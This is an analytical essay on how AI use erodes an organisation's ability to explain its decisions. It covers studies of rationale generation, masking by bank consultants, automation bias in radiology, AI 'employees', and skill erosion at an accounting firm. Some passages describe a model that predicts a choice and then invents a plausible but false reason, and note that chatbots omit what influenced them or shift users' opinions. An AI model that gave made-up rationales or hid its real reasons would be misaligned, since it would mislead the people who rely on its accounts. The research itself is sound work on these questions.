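Part of the confusion arises because people use "explanation" to mean several different things. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three of them. The paper is about researchers who use language models to account for human choices, but the distinction applies equally well to an organisation trying to account for its own choices.

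*Decision prediction* means correctly forecasting a choice. A model that had read the foundation's old files might predict which applications the committee will refuse. *Rationale generation* means producing a coherent and believable reason for a choice, such as a paragraph about a weak budget. *Decision explanation* requires evidence that the reason given matches what produced the choice. A model could manage the first two without the third. It might learn from the files that the committee never funds two theatres in one town, use that to predict a refusal, and then give a weak budget as the reason because refusal letters are usually about budgets.

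Wang argues that the first two together do not establish the third, because a system that predicts well and then makes up a convincing explanation would pass the same tests. To support a stronger claim, someone has to specify what the account is supposed to be right about, then find evidence that a made-up explanation could not match. One way is to give a second model only the outcome and ask it for reasons. If its reasons are just as convincing, then convincing reasons are not evidence that the account found the cause. Another is to withhold or swap the outcome and check whether the account stays the same.

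If the committee turned the theatre down because of its budget, the same theatre with a better budget would have got the money. If the unwritten rule was the reason, a better budget would have made no difference, but the same theatre in another town would have been funded. The foundation could test this by giving the committee two invented applications, one with a better budget and one from another town, although members who remembered the original might guess that they were being tested.

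The same distinction limits what a decision policy can show. A regression can predict a model's approvals well, as it did in the credit study, and still misidentify their causes. Long loans tend to be large, for example, so the regression can give weight to loan length when the model was responding to loan size. Changing one item at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, gives better evidence of what caused a decision, though it takes many more runs.

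Offices often ask for a justification of a decision and treat it as an account of how the decision was made. For example, a manager decides to refuse an application, then gives a chatbot the file and the result and asks for a letter explaining the refusal. The chatbot took no part in the decision, but its letter may still be useful if the manager compares it with her own reasons and corrects it. If she doesn't, the organisation may be left with a letter giving reasons she didn't use.

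### Whose idea it was

An employee who remembers what she took from a chatbot and what she added can fill in some of what the model's text leaves out. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember this distinction after a week.

They asked 184 people in the US and the UK to think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants wrote down each idea in a few keywords and later expanded it into a sentence. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, had been their own or had come with AI support.

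| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

The last row describes the committee member's situation, because she put the chatbot's point in her own words. In the experiment, people who had done something similar usually said afterwards that the idea was theirs. They had only two answers to choose from, so they were right less often than if they had guessed at random.

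According to psychologists who study *source memory*, people rarely store a record of where a thought came from. They infer it from the qualities of the memory, including any trace of mental effort. Writing a sentence leaves such a trace, so a person who remembers composing the sentence may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that she also had the idea. The table's third row fits this explanation too, since people who had let the chatbot write up their own ideas often credited it with the ideas as well.

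Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percentage points for ideas and 6 for sentences. They were slightly worse at remembering working on a solution at all if the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording.

A week-old list of 40 small ideas is easier to misremember than a decision with consequences. Participants in the chatbot condition also had to copy and paste from the chatbot and could only delete text, an unusual way to work in an office. But questions about real decisions tend to come months or years later, when an employee may have handled hundreds of similar files. An organisation that relies on staff to say afterwards where AI was involved should expect honest mistakes, both reports of AI involvement where there was none and failures to report it where there was some.

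An assistant can also change what a person thinks before there is anything to remember. Zindulka and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and colleagues showing that language models can influence their users' opinions, and the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also suggests this. Someone whose view has shifted this way may sincerely give reasons that are now her own, but a later reader can't learn from them that she leaned the other way before she opened the chatbot, or which argument changed her mind.

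Organisations can't assume that staff will read the explanations they are offered, because some users would rather not know why a system recommends what it does. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But if their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or left out demographics, which suggests that participants were avoiding an uncomfortable discovery and not just extra reading. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have made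 their decisions more accurate.

### A bank whose staff could not explain its refusals

When a bank refuses a loan, the person who has to explain why may have had no part in the decision. The best-documented case is a German banking group with about 135,000 employees. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) call the group Main Finance and its lending system CleverLoan, both pseudonyms. In 2019 they interviewed 53 people at the bank, 39 of them loan consultants, and 11 at the system's supplier.

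Consultants used to decide on small private loans themselves. They looked at income and debts, but also relied on their impression of the customer, whom they might have known for years. An earlier version of the CleverLoan software made recommendations that they could ignore. From 2017, CleverLoan made every decision on loans of up to about $100,000 and set the terms. The consultant entered the customer's details and, within minutes, got an approval or a rejection that she could not change but still had to pass on to the customer.

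The bank made the change because online competitors were faster and management blamed high default rates on consultants' inconsistent judgement. Strich and colleagues report that after the change, defaults fell, profits rose, and successful applicants could get their money the same day.

The bank also knew less about its decision rules. European law required the rules to be comprehensible and open to checking, and they were, but only a few people at the supplier knew them. The supplier did not share them with anyone at the bank, including its managers. The rules also changed over time. After many refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, the system identified people who had recently moved there as more likely to default, and began to refuse anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve this criterion. The bank's consultants could learn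 of a change only by noticing that the results were different.

For rejections, CleverLoan gave some guidance on what to tell the customer, but it did not always help. One consultant told the researchers that the system's score was in the background, and reported sometimes being unable to explain convincingly why a loan was impossible.

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes what happened next. The paper does not name the system, but the bank appears to be the same one, because this study and the earlier one share a researcher and give the same number of employees and year of introduction. Between January 2019 and January 2025, Mayer spoke to 55 loan consultants and 15 customers and spent about 31 days observing the consultants' work.

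When the system rejected an application, it produced a page of bullet points that approximated its reasons. Consultants often found these baffling. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the system had rejected for an "unstable financial situation". Many consultants kept the screen turned away from the customer and instead gave reasons from their own experience, such as a bad credit history or a new income threshold. One said it was convenient to blame inflation or the currency market for a changed threshold, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

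Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*. Staff hide the system's part in a decision by giving familiar professional reasons that did not determine it. The consultants talked as if they had made the decision themselves because they feared losing their jobs, not because they wanted to protect the software. They were afraid that customers would apply online instead if they learned how little the consultants now decided.

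In one meeting that Mayer observed, a consultant told a customer that his credit history was the problem. The customer was surprised, because he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry the customer did not know about. The customer found this odd but did not pursue it.

Customers seldom pushed any harder for explanations. Most applied for a loan only once or a few times in several years, assumed the consultant knew best, and could try another bank if they were unconvinced. Consultants therefore had little reason to look for better explanations, and masking continued. On a final visit in 2025, a manager was worried about the business model, because a bank that sells personal advice has trouble showing what the advice is worth if the adviser neither makes nor understands the decision.

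The evidence comes from interviews and observation, so nobody knows what share of refusals came with invented reasons. The two papers may also draw on some of the same conversations. In the 2021 paper, consultants who had come from the service desk with little lending experience were happy to show customers the rejection on the screen because it ended the argument. But Mayer and colleagues do not separate newcomers from experienced consultants, so it is unclear whether the newcomers took up masking later or whether it was mainly done by people who had once made these decisions themselves.

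### Recruiters who showed the scores

An obvious remedy for masking is to tell people that a system made the decision. Mayer and colleagues also studied recruiters who did this, at a consumer goods company with more than 200,000 employees. From mid-2018, an AI tool chose candidates for interview based on their personality traits. Recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters, but they had to present the chosen candidates to senior managers, who had long had a low opinion of recruiters' judgement. The tool's scores and graphs looked more objective, so the recruiters put them on their slides.

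The managers were impressed at first, but then they began to ask what the numbers meant. One asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad and, when told it was low, asked why. Everybody in the room knew that a system had chosen the candidate, but nobody could explain the choice. The recruiters often had no answer to the managers' questions, and one admitted to having "no clue" why the tool had picked out particular traits.

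From late 2019, recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new report that compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. Managers liked it and used it in their decisions. During one discussion, a manager who had doubts about a candidate's motivation pointed to her AI score, the highest of the group, as a reason to take the risk. The recruiters had chosen the comparison groups and written the trait descriptions, but they presented the result as the tool's own neutral output. Unlike the bank staff, who had hidden the system's role, the recruiters hid their own, so a manager who wanted to question the choice of comparison group would not have known whom to ask.

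Workers at a plant-breeding company did better. They had sorted seeds by eye and hand until a machine took over. At first they masked its decisions much as the loan consultants did, citing colour or size whatever the machine's reason had been. But the colleagues who received these explanations had to decide which country to send each batch to, and they kept coming back because "colour" didn't help with that. The sorters began to study the machine's images and compare them with how the seeds later grew, and eventually they met weekly to review the results.

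Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to contact. The sorters and recruiters repeatedly dealt with the same people and heard their complaints, while the consultants did not. This is plausible, but the three workplaces also differ in many other ways. For example, how well a batch of seeds grows is an independent check on the machine that passed it, but a loan consultant never finds out whether a customer the system refused would have repaid.

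### People misreport their own reasons too

There is good reason to think that many people's accounts of their own decisions were already unreliable before AI was involved. If they were just as unreliable then, none of this would matter much. Wang cites research suggesting that people may have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, a view psychologists associate mainly with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Wang also cites experiments on *choice blindness*, in which a participant chooses between options, the experimenter secretly swaps the result, and the participant gives convincing reasons for a choice they never made.

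A consultant who refused a loan in 2010 and cited the customer's irregular spending may have been reacting to the customer's manner or clothes. The bank's managers thought personal impressions had too much influence, and its falling default rates suggest their concern was reasonable. Even before it replaced the consultants, the bank did not know exactly why it lent money.

The change in 2017 did affect what happened when a stated reason was wrong. Before then, a customer who could show that his credit history was clean was talking to someone who could reconsider, or offer the loan at a higher rate. Even if the stated reason had not been the real one, disproving it might have changed the result. After 2017, the customer with no debts could have proved that he had none and still left without a loan. Unlike people in a choice-blindness experiment, who believe the reasons they give, a consultant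 who made up an income threshold knew that it was not the reason for the refusal.

A chatbot may leave out what influenced its answer, and an employee who adopts the answer may then misremember how she came to agree with it. Employees who use the same model are also exposed to the same unstated preferences, such as those Arcuschin and colleagues found.

In one respect, though, AI makes hidden reasons easier to find. Whoever runs a model can give it 2,500 loan applications twice, with one sentence changed, and learn which details change its decisions without having to trust its explanations. The model can process them all in an afternoon, whereas a loan officer would notice the repetition. This test requires access to the system, which the bank's consultants had only through the entry form. Some consultants still experimented by changing the length of a customer's stay in Germany, which they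 suspected mattered, from one year to two, and the result turned from red to green. The supplier eventually introduced software to detect such changes because the consultants were submitting the false figures as real applications.

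## How trust moves from the procedure to the system

The foundation's committee could never prove that it had picked the right twelve projects, but it trusted its choices because of how it had made them. Two members read each application, all five discussed it, and the chair signed the list. If the first reader misread a budget, the second might notice. The procedure also meant that several people knew each application and could answer questions about it.

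Now the committee lets an AI assistant do the first reading and draft an assessment, which a member compares with the application. For several rounds the drafts pass this check, and members begin to accept new drafts because the earlier ones were fine. Then a member points out that this second reading takes forty hours a round and hasn't found an error since the spring, so the committee drops it. When a new member asks a year later how anyone knows the assessments are right, the others can only answer that the assistant has always been right before.

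When mistakes are rare, finding none is weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. If the assistant makes a serious mistake in 2% of applications and the second reader catches half of those, she will find a mistake in one file in a hundred on average. The chance that she gets through a round of forty without finding any is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If she has grown used to good drafts and now catches only one mistake in ten, the chance is 0.998⁴⁰, or 92%. Checking less carefully therefore makes the assistant look better, which makes it easier to argue for dropping the check.

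Once the committee drops the second reading, it also stops collecting evidence about whether the drafts are accurate. Until then, a person had compared each good draft with the application. Without that comparison, a wrong assessment looks just like a right one unless an applicant complains.

### How a run of good answers builds trust

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

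Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a system's suggestion over contrary evidence. The study was designed to open with a run of correct suggestions, so these figures don't show how much of the effect came from that run. A real product that was wrong this often might lose its users' trust fairly quickly.

Engineers at the AI developer Anthropic described a slower version of the same process. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its Claude models and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). One engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps. The engineer had first used Maps only for unknown routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute, taking any detour it suggested. The engineer now used Claude's coding tool in a similar way.

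The company's usage data suggest the same thing. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages in a coding session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest chain of actions the tool took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. Better models could produce this change without anybody becoming less careful. More than half of the staff also said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Engineers can also run code to see whether it works, but a grants committee has no comparable test.

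### Three hospital departments with equally opaque tools

People do not always come to rely on a system whose workings they can't see. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) provides evidence of this from a study of 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. The researchers watched them work for more than 500 hours over ten months, documented over 1,000 cases and carried out 33 interviews.

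Radiologists in three departments each used a different AI tool: one looked for lung cancer on CT scans, one looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and one assessed children's bone maturity from hand x-rays. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own judgement first and then clicked to see the tool's result. In all three departments, the tool's result usually differed from the radiologist's judgement, and the radiologists became less certain.

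Only the lung specialists regularly built the tool's results into their diagnoses. They looked for nodules, small pale spots that can look much like the hundreds of normal spots on a scan. The tool circled suspected nodules, often in places the radiologist had passed over. The radiologist would then zoom in on the area, scroll through the neighbouring images, change the contrast, and check earlier scans to see whether the spot had changed. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps *interrogation practices*, which experts use to probe an AI result and relate it to their independent judgement. When the tool marked three areas that one radiologist had not, he examined each, rejected the first and added the other two to his diagnosis.

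The radiologist still didn't know why the tool had marked those two areas, but he had looked at them himself and could explain his diagnosis by describing what he saw on the scan. After the chatbot criticised the theatre's budget, the foundation's committee member could have done much the same by opening the budget and finding the figures that didn't add up.

Interrogation took time, and the radiologists were already overstretched. They asked colleagues for a second opinion only when they were particularly unsure, but the tool produced one for every case, including the simple ones. The lung specialists thought the tool was worth the extra work, and one called it "mission-critical". They also came to depend on it. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician, worked on another case while she waited, and then reluctantly wrote her report without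 it.

The breast specialists mostly ignored their tool. Each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes a case. When the tool marked something they had judged normal, they glanced at it and moved on. One said the marked calcium deposits looked identical to others the tool had not marked. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," said another. They were also unmoved when the tool failed to mark something that worried them.

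In the children's department, radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool for estimating bone age, because they saw the task as straightforward pattern recognition. They compared each x-ray with a textbook that has one standard image per year of age. The tool gave results such as 11 years 8 months, and nobody could tell how it arrived at the months. In published tests, it had agreed with radiologists more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. At this hospital, the age it gave roughly matched the radiologist's estimate in only about a third of cases. When the two differed, the radiologists looked at the x-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new, and usually kept their original answer.

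Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments. The lung tool helped radiologists with their hardest task, spotting nodules, whereas the breast specialists struggled more with deciding whether an abnormality was malignant. The breast specialists also had the least time. Finally, a CT scan contains many images that a radiologist can search for new evidence, while a hand x-ray is a single picture. With only three departments, the study can't show which of these reasons mattered most. It also had no data on long-term patient outcomes, so it's unclear whether the breast specialists were right to ignore their tool or missed cancers by doing so.

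Using a tool's results in a diagnosis is very different from merely opening them, but a hospital could easily count both as "radiologist plus AI". Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung specialists' approach *engaged augmentation* and the other two departments' approach *unengaged*. The second term covers both accepting results without reflection and dismissing them, although the researchers mainly observed dismissal.

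### What tips people towards deferring

Time pressure alone doesn't explain why some people defer to a system and others dismiss it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their minds are busy. The breast specialists also skipped theirs, but they fell back on their own judgement.

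The effort it takes to disagree with an AI seems to affect whether people do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The hospital's radiologists had already formed an opinion when they opened the tool's result, so ignoring it was the easy option. But an office worker who starts from a chatbot's draft can accept it without doing any work.

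Evidence that seems to support an answer can also persuade people to accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

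The second group of cases measures automation bias in the usual way, by whether people give up a correct judgement because of wrong output. When the model was wrong and physicians saw no source that supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the model, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians decided what counted as support, so those already half convinced by the model may have read its sources more generously. Overall, the physicians resisted wrong advice about two thirds of the time, which Chanda and colleagues distinguish from blanket deference.

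These physicians checked material that the system had chosen, whereas the lung specialists could search the whole scan. If a committee member asks a chatbot to quote the passages behind its criticism of the budget, she can check those quotes, but she won't see a passage that answers the criticism unless the chatbot includes it. Visual explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

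Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes from doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the trial found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors accepted an occasional wrong suggestion, because a few changed decisions would hardly alter the notes as a whole.

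### A bank where people validated results they didn't understand

An organisation can keep its checks and still lose track of how its results are produced. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports on two years of observing four groups in an investment bank, where junior and senior bankers produced financial analyses with software that contained algorithms. All the groups had *validating practices*, Anthony's term for actions that confirm whether an analysis is trustworthy, but bankers could carry them out without understanding the calculations.

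The groups divided the work in one of two ways. In some, the juniors assembled the material and ran the software, and only the seniors interpreted the results. Everyone in these groups routinely took the algorithms for granted. In the others, the juniors also interpreted what they had produced, and the seniors commented on their reasoning and choices. Bankers in these groups understood how the algorithms could affect an analysis.

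A likely reason is that the first arrangement gave nobody a reason to connect the inputs with the conclusion. The junior banker knew which figures had gone in, but the senior banker, who hadn't chosen them, had to explain the result. Each could reasonably have assumed that the other knew the rest. When a senior banker asks a junior why she made a particular choice, both have to think about what the software does with it.

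The foundation would have the first arrangement if an assistant officer ran applications through a chatbot and the committee discussed only the summaries. The committee could discuss them seriously and at length, and keep accurate minutes, without anyone asking why a summary emphasised the budget.

Anthony's evidence is observational, and groups that shared the interpreting may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the kind of deals they handled or how senior bankers treated juniors. In a theoretical essay in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), Anthony proposes that status dynamics can also shape whether workers try to understand the assumptions in their tools. The bank's software was also more predictable than a chatbot, since a financial model generally gives the same output for the same inputs. A banker who wanted to understand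 it could change one figure and see how the output changed.

### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

A manager's signature is often the last step of a procedure and the one organisations are least likely to drop. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check a document less carefully if they believe an AI "employee" produced it. AI agents are systems that can carry out tasks on their own, and some companies now give them a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. Of 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart.

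In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with errors planted in them. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human one. The documents were identical across the groups. Afterwards the managers could ask for a further review, and they divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

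Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | about 72% |
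| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of their flagged items that were errors. These managers thus did a worse job of reviewing, and they more often asked someone else to check too. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles summed up their attitude as "it's already not my job". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong at that workplace, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

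Some of the extra requests for review may have come from managers who realised that they had done badly, rather than from managers avoiding responsibility. Managers earned money for requesting a further review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost money for requesting one if they had found most of them.

The subgroup is also small, with only about 60 managers per label if it made up 23% of the final sample. And companies choose whether to put AI on their charts, so the experiment can't show that doing so makes managers less careful. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI didn't account for the pattern, but other differences might. Much of the publicity leaves out the subgroup. A summary of the team's Harvard Business Review article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that a study of more than 1,200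 managers found an 18% drop in errors caught, as if the effect were general.

### Asking the system before asking a colleague

Much of an organisation's checking has never been part of a formal procedure. A grants officer who is unsure about a budget asks the person at the next desk. That person may disagree or ask to see the figures, and afterwards both of them know there was a doubt.

At Anthropic, employees now take many such questions to Claude first. One employee reported asking far more questions than before, with "80-90%" of them going to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff said their team's way of working together had not changed. This can be true even with heavy use of Claude, because someone who asks five times as many questions as before and sends 80%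 of them to Claude still asks colleagues the same number. The company was studying heavy users of its own product, and their answers were not anonymous.

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, found a modest decline among a broader group of workers. They asked 248 office professionals to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI and to rate how likely they would be to turn to a colleague afterwards. The AI scenarios lowered the rating by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41, and was 0.26 for checking a piece of work. When people wanted a colleague to confirm their view, the drop was 0.17 and could have been due to chance.

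These are small changes in what people said they would do on imaginary tasks. Still, brainstorming is when a group first decides which options and considerations to take seriously. If an officer chooses these with a chatbot and then asks a colleague to confirm the result, the colleague may never learn what the officer left out.

Participants were about 0.3 points more willing to approach colleagues when the imagined AI use was in a shared workspace rather than a private one. Some explained that a colleague could already see the context, so they wouldn't have to start from scratch. Unlike a private chat, a shared workspace also lets a colleague read what someone asked the system.

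### Whether it is enough that the system is reliable

A defender of the new arrangement can argue that people don't need to be able to explain a system if it works well, since they already rely on calculators and blood tests without being able to explain them. A leader of AI research at the hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied told them, "I don't think you need to do any explaining," as long as users can see that the tool performs well. The German bank's lending system could be defended in a similar way, because defaults fell after it took over from the consultants.

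Lebovitz and colleagues reply that this view doesn't match how professionals behave, since two departments ignored tools with excellent published results. Their example shows that a good record may fail to persuade people, but not that people are right to doubt the tool. If the breast cancer tool was as accurate as the published studies suggested, ignoring it may have been a mistake.

*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* objects that a doctor who uses an opaque but reliable system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return does not gain knowledge, even if the prediction is true. The doctor cannot check the prediction, and the system might be malfunctioning, so the paper argues that the doctor is right only by luck. This argument relies on a *safety condition*, roughly that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it.

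This standard may be stricter than an organisation needs. Doctors routinely act on probabilities, and a prediction that is very likely to be true can justify a treatment even if it doesn't count as knowledge. An undetected malfunction is still a practical risk, which laboratories manage by regularly testing samples whose values they already know. People who trust a blood test are partly trusting that procedure.

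A human check can still be useful when the system is more accurate than the human. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, an expert does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The system is right and the expert wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases. The expert is right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The expert is therefore right in about a third of their disagreements. Always following the system gives 95% accuracy. If further questioning settled every disagreement correctly, accuracy would reach 99.5%, because only the cases in which both are wrong would remain. But if the expert can't tell which disagreements to pursue, or has under three minutes to do it, following the system is the better policy.

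Reliability can therefore be a good reason to accept an answer, but an organisation first has to establish it, and many decisions have no later outcome to measure it against. A biopsy or a later scan can eventually show whether a lung nodule was cancer, but no later event will show that the theatre should have been refused. The foundation could test whether its assistant agrees with the committee's past decisions, but an assistant that agreed perfectly would also have reproduced the unwritten rule against funding two theatres in one town.

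Even a well-established record doesn't help the foundation defend a particular decision. If the theatre asks what it should change, the foundation can reply that the assistant is right 95% of the time, so the refusal was probably correct. The theatre still won't know whether to work on its budget or move to another town. The foundation could give the same reply to all 28 unsuccessful applicants, including the one or two whom the assistant misjudged.

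The assistant's good record also doesn't help the foundation change its policy. If the trustees decide that benefit to local people should count for more, they can change its weight on a score sheet. But if all they know about the assistant is that its assessments have been good, they don't know how much weight it gives to local benefit now. They can instruct it to give more, but its record comes from decisions made under the old policy.

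The assistant may also change. At the hospital, each tool stayed the same during the study because US rules did not allow an approved system to keep learning, and the vendor needed further approval for a new version. An office chatbot has no such guarantee, and its role can grow from summarising applications to ranking them without a formal decision. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns company boards that safeguards tend to describe a system as it was when the company bought or reviewed it, which may not be how it works now. If the system's role has changed unnoticed, the people accountable for its decisions may be vouching for a process the organisation no longer follows.

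## How people lose the skill to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the foundation wants to know why its assistant rated the youth theatre poorly. A member has to open the application, judge whether the budget is realistic for a theatre of that size, and compare it with the budgets of funded applicants. This is the same work she would have done to assess the application herself. She also needs to understand the case for the projects that won.

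Notes made at the time of a decision help mainly readers who know the work. The note "budget unconvincing" is useful to someone who knows what youth theatres usually spend on staff and halls. Some reasons are easier to check than to find, since anyone with a calculator can confirm that a column of figures doesn't add up. Judging whether that mistake was serious enough to decide the case takes more experience.

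*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls the loss of such ability "skill erosion" rather than "deskilling", because some writers use "deskilling" for a deliberate management strategy. It cites Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), in which managers shift work to less skilled employees to save money and gain control. Managers who plan the loss of a skill know about it and can adjust people's duties to match. Skill erosion is an unplanned side effect, so job descriptions and legal duties may still assume a skill that the staff no longer have.

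The German bank came closer to Braverman's case, because its managers deliberately took lending decisions away from the consultants. But managers at the accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied expected the staff to remain experts.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, operates from northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. One unit does the accounting for other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. This includes *fixed asset management*, which means tracking the value of things like buildings, machines and cars.

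A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, but the amount it writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount it claims for tax. It might write off €20,000 in a year and claim only €5,000. An accountant then has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. If she doesn't, the mismatch between the accounts and the tax records grows, and after a few years, across hundreds of assets, it is hard to find where it began. The law where AccComp is based changes often and offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by working through cases.

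Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant entered the price of an asset and a depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the rest and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. Its output even included answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask, and an accountant called Mary remembered copying these into her replies without much thought. (All the names are pseudonyms.)

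FAMSyst users could press F1 to see the logic behind a step, or extract a spreadsheet showing how the program had calculated a figure, but the accountants rarely looked. An earlier report on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), quotes one accountant who joked that "the software was so perfect" that she didn't need to think about such things.

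In 2015, AccComp's managers replaced several systems with a single one to standardise the firm's work. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel, and they struggled. Sue, who had worked at the firm for about 15 years, felt unsure how to do the task.

FAMSyst had been automatically allocating the differences between the accounts and the tax records. The accountants didn't know this was necessary, so after the change it didn't get done. Some months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began to ask why balance sheets didn't match, and one client wanted to know how it could now trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's vendor to trace the differences and produce correct tax reports.

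Carol, who ran the unit and knew the task well, was surprised by how little the accountants understood. When she asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

The researchers discovered this skill erosion by chance in 2016, while interviewing staff about automation. By 2020 they had done 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the vendor and one at a national accounting association. Only four of the 16 had experienced skill erosion themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested the accountants before 2008, so nobody can say how much skill they lost. At least one, Amy, had never managed fixed assets without FAMSyst, so she had never acquired the skill, though the effect on a client who wanted an explanation was much the same.

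### The feedback model

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened with a diagram of feedback loops. A *balancing* loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, while a *reinforcing* loop amplifies it. They start from a pattern called *shifting the burden*, in which people relieve a symptom and so neglect the underlying problem. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee feels better straight away but may put off getting more sleep.

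At AccComp, the symptom was that managing fixed assets was slow and difficult. Two balancing loops could relieve it. In the *mindfulness loop*, accountants respond to a difficult task by working attentively, and as they become more skilled, the task eventually gets easier. In the *reliance loop*, they hand the task to the software, which makes the task easier at once.

A firm can benefit from both loops, but reliance also sets off two reinforcing loops. The *individual skill-erosion loop* begins when accountants rely on software that rarely fails. They become complacent and work less attentively, and their skill declines. Doing the task by hand becomes harder, so they have even more reason to rely on the software.

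In the *organisational skill-erosion loop*, reliance frees the accountants' time and improves the firm's performance, so managers see no reason to insist on training. AccComp had appointed one accountant as a "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on what they learned. The others could attend if they wished, and nobody assessed their skills. The key user was unhappy with the decision to drop FAMSyst and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

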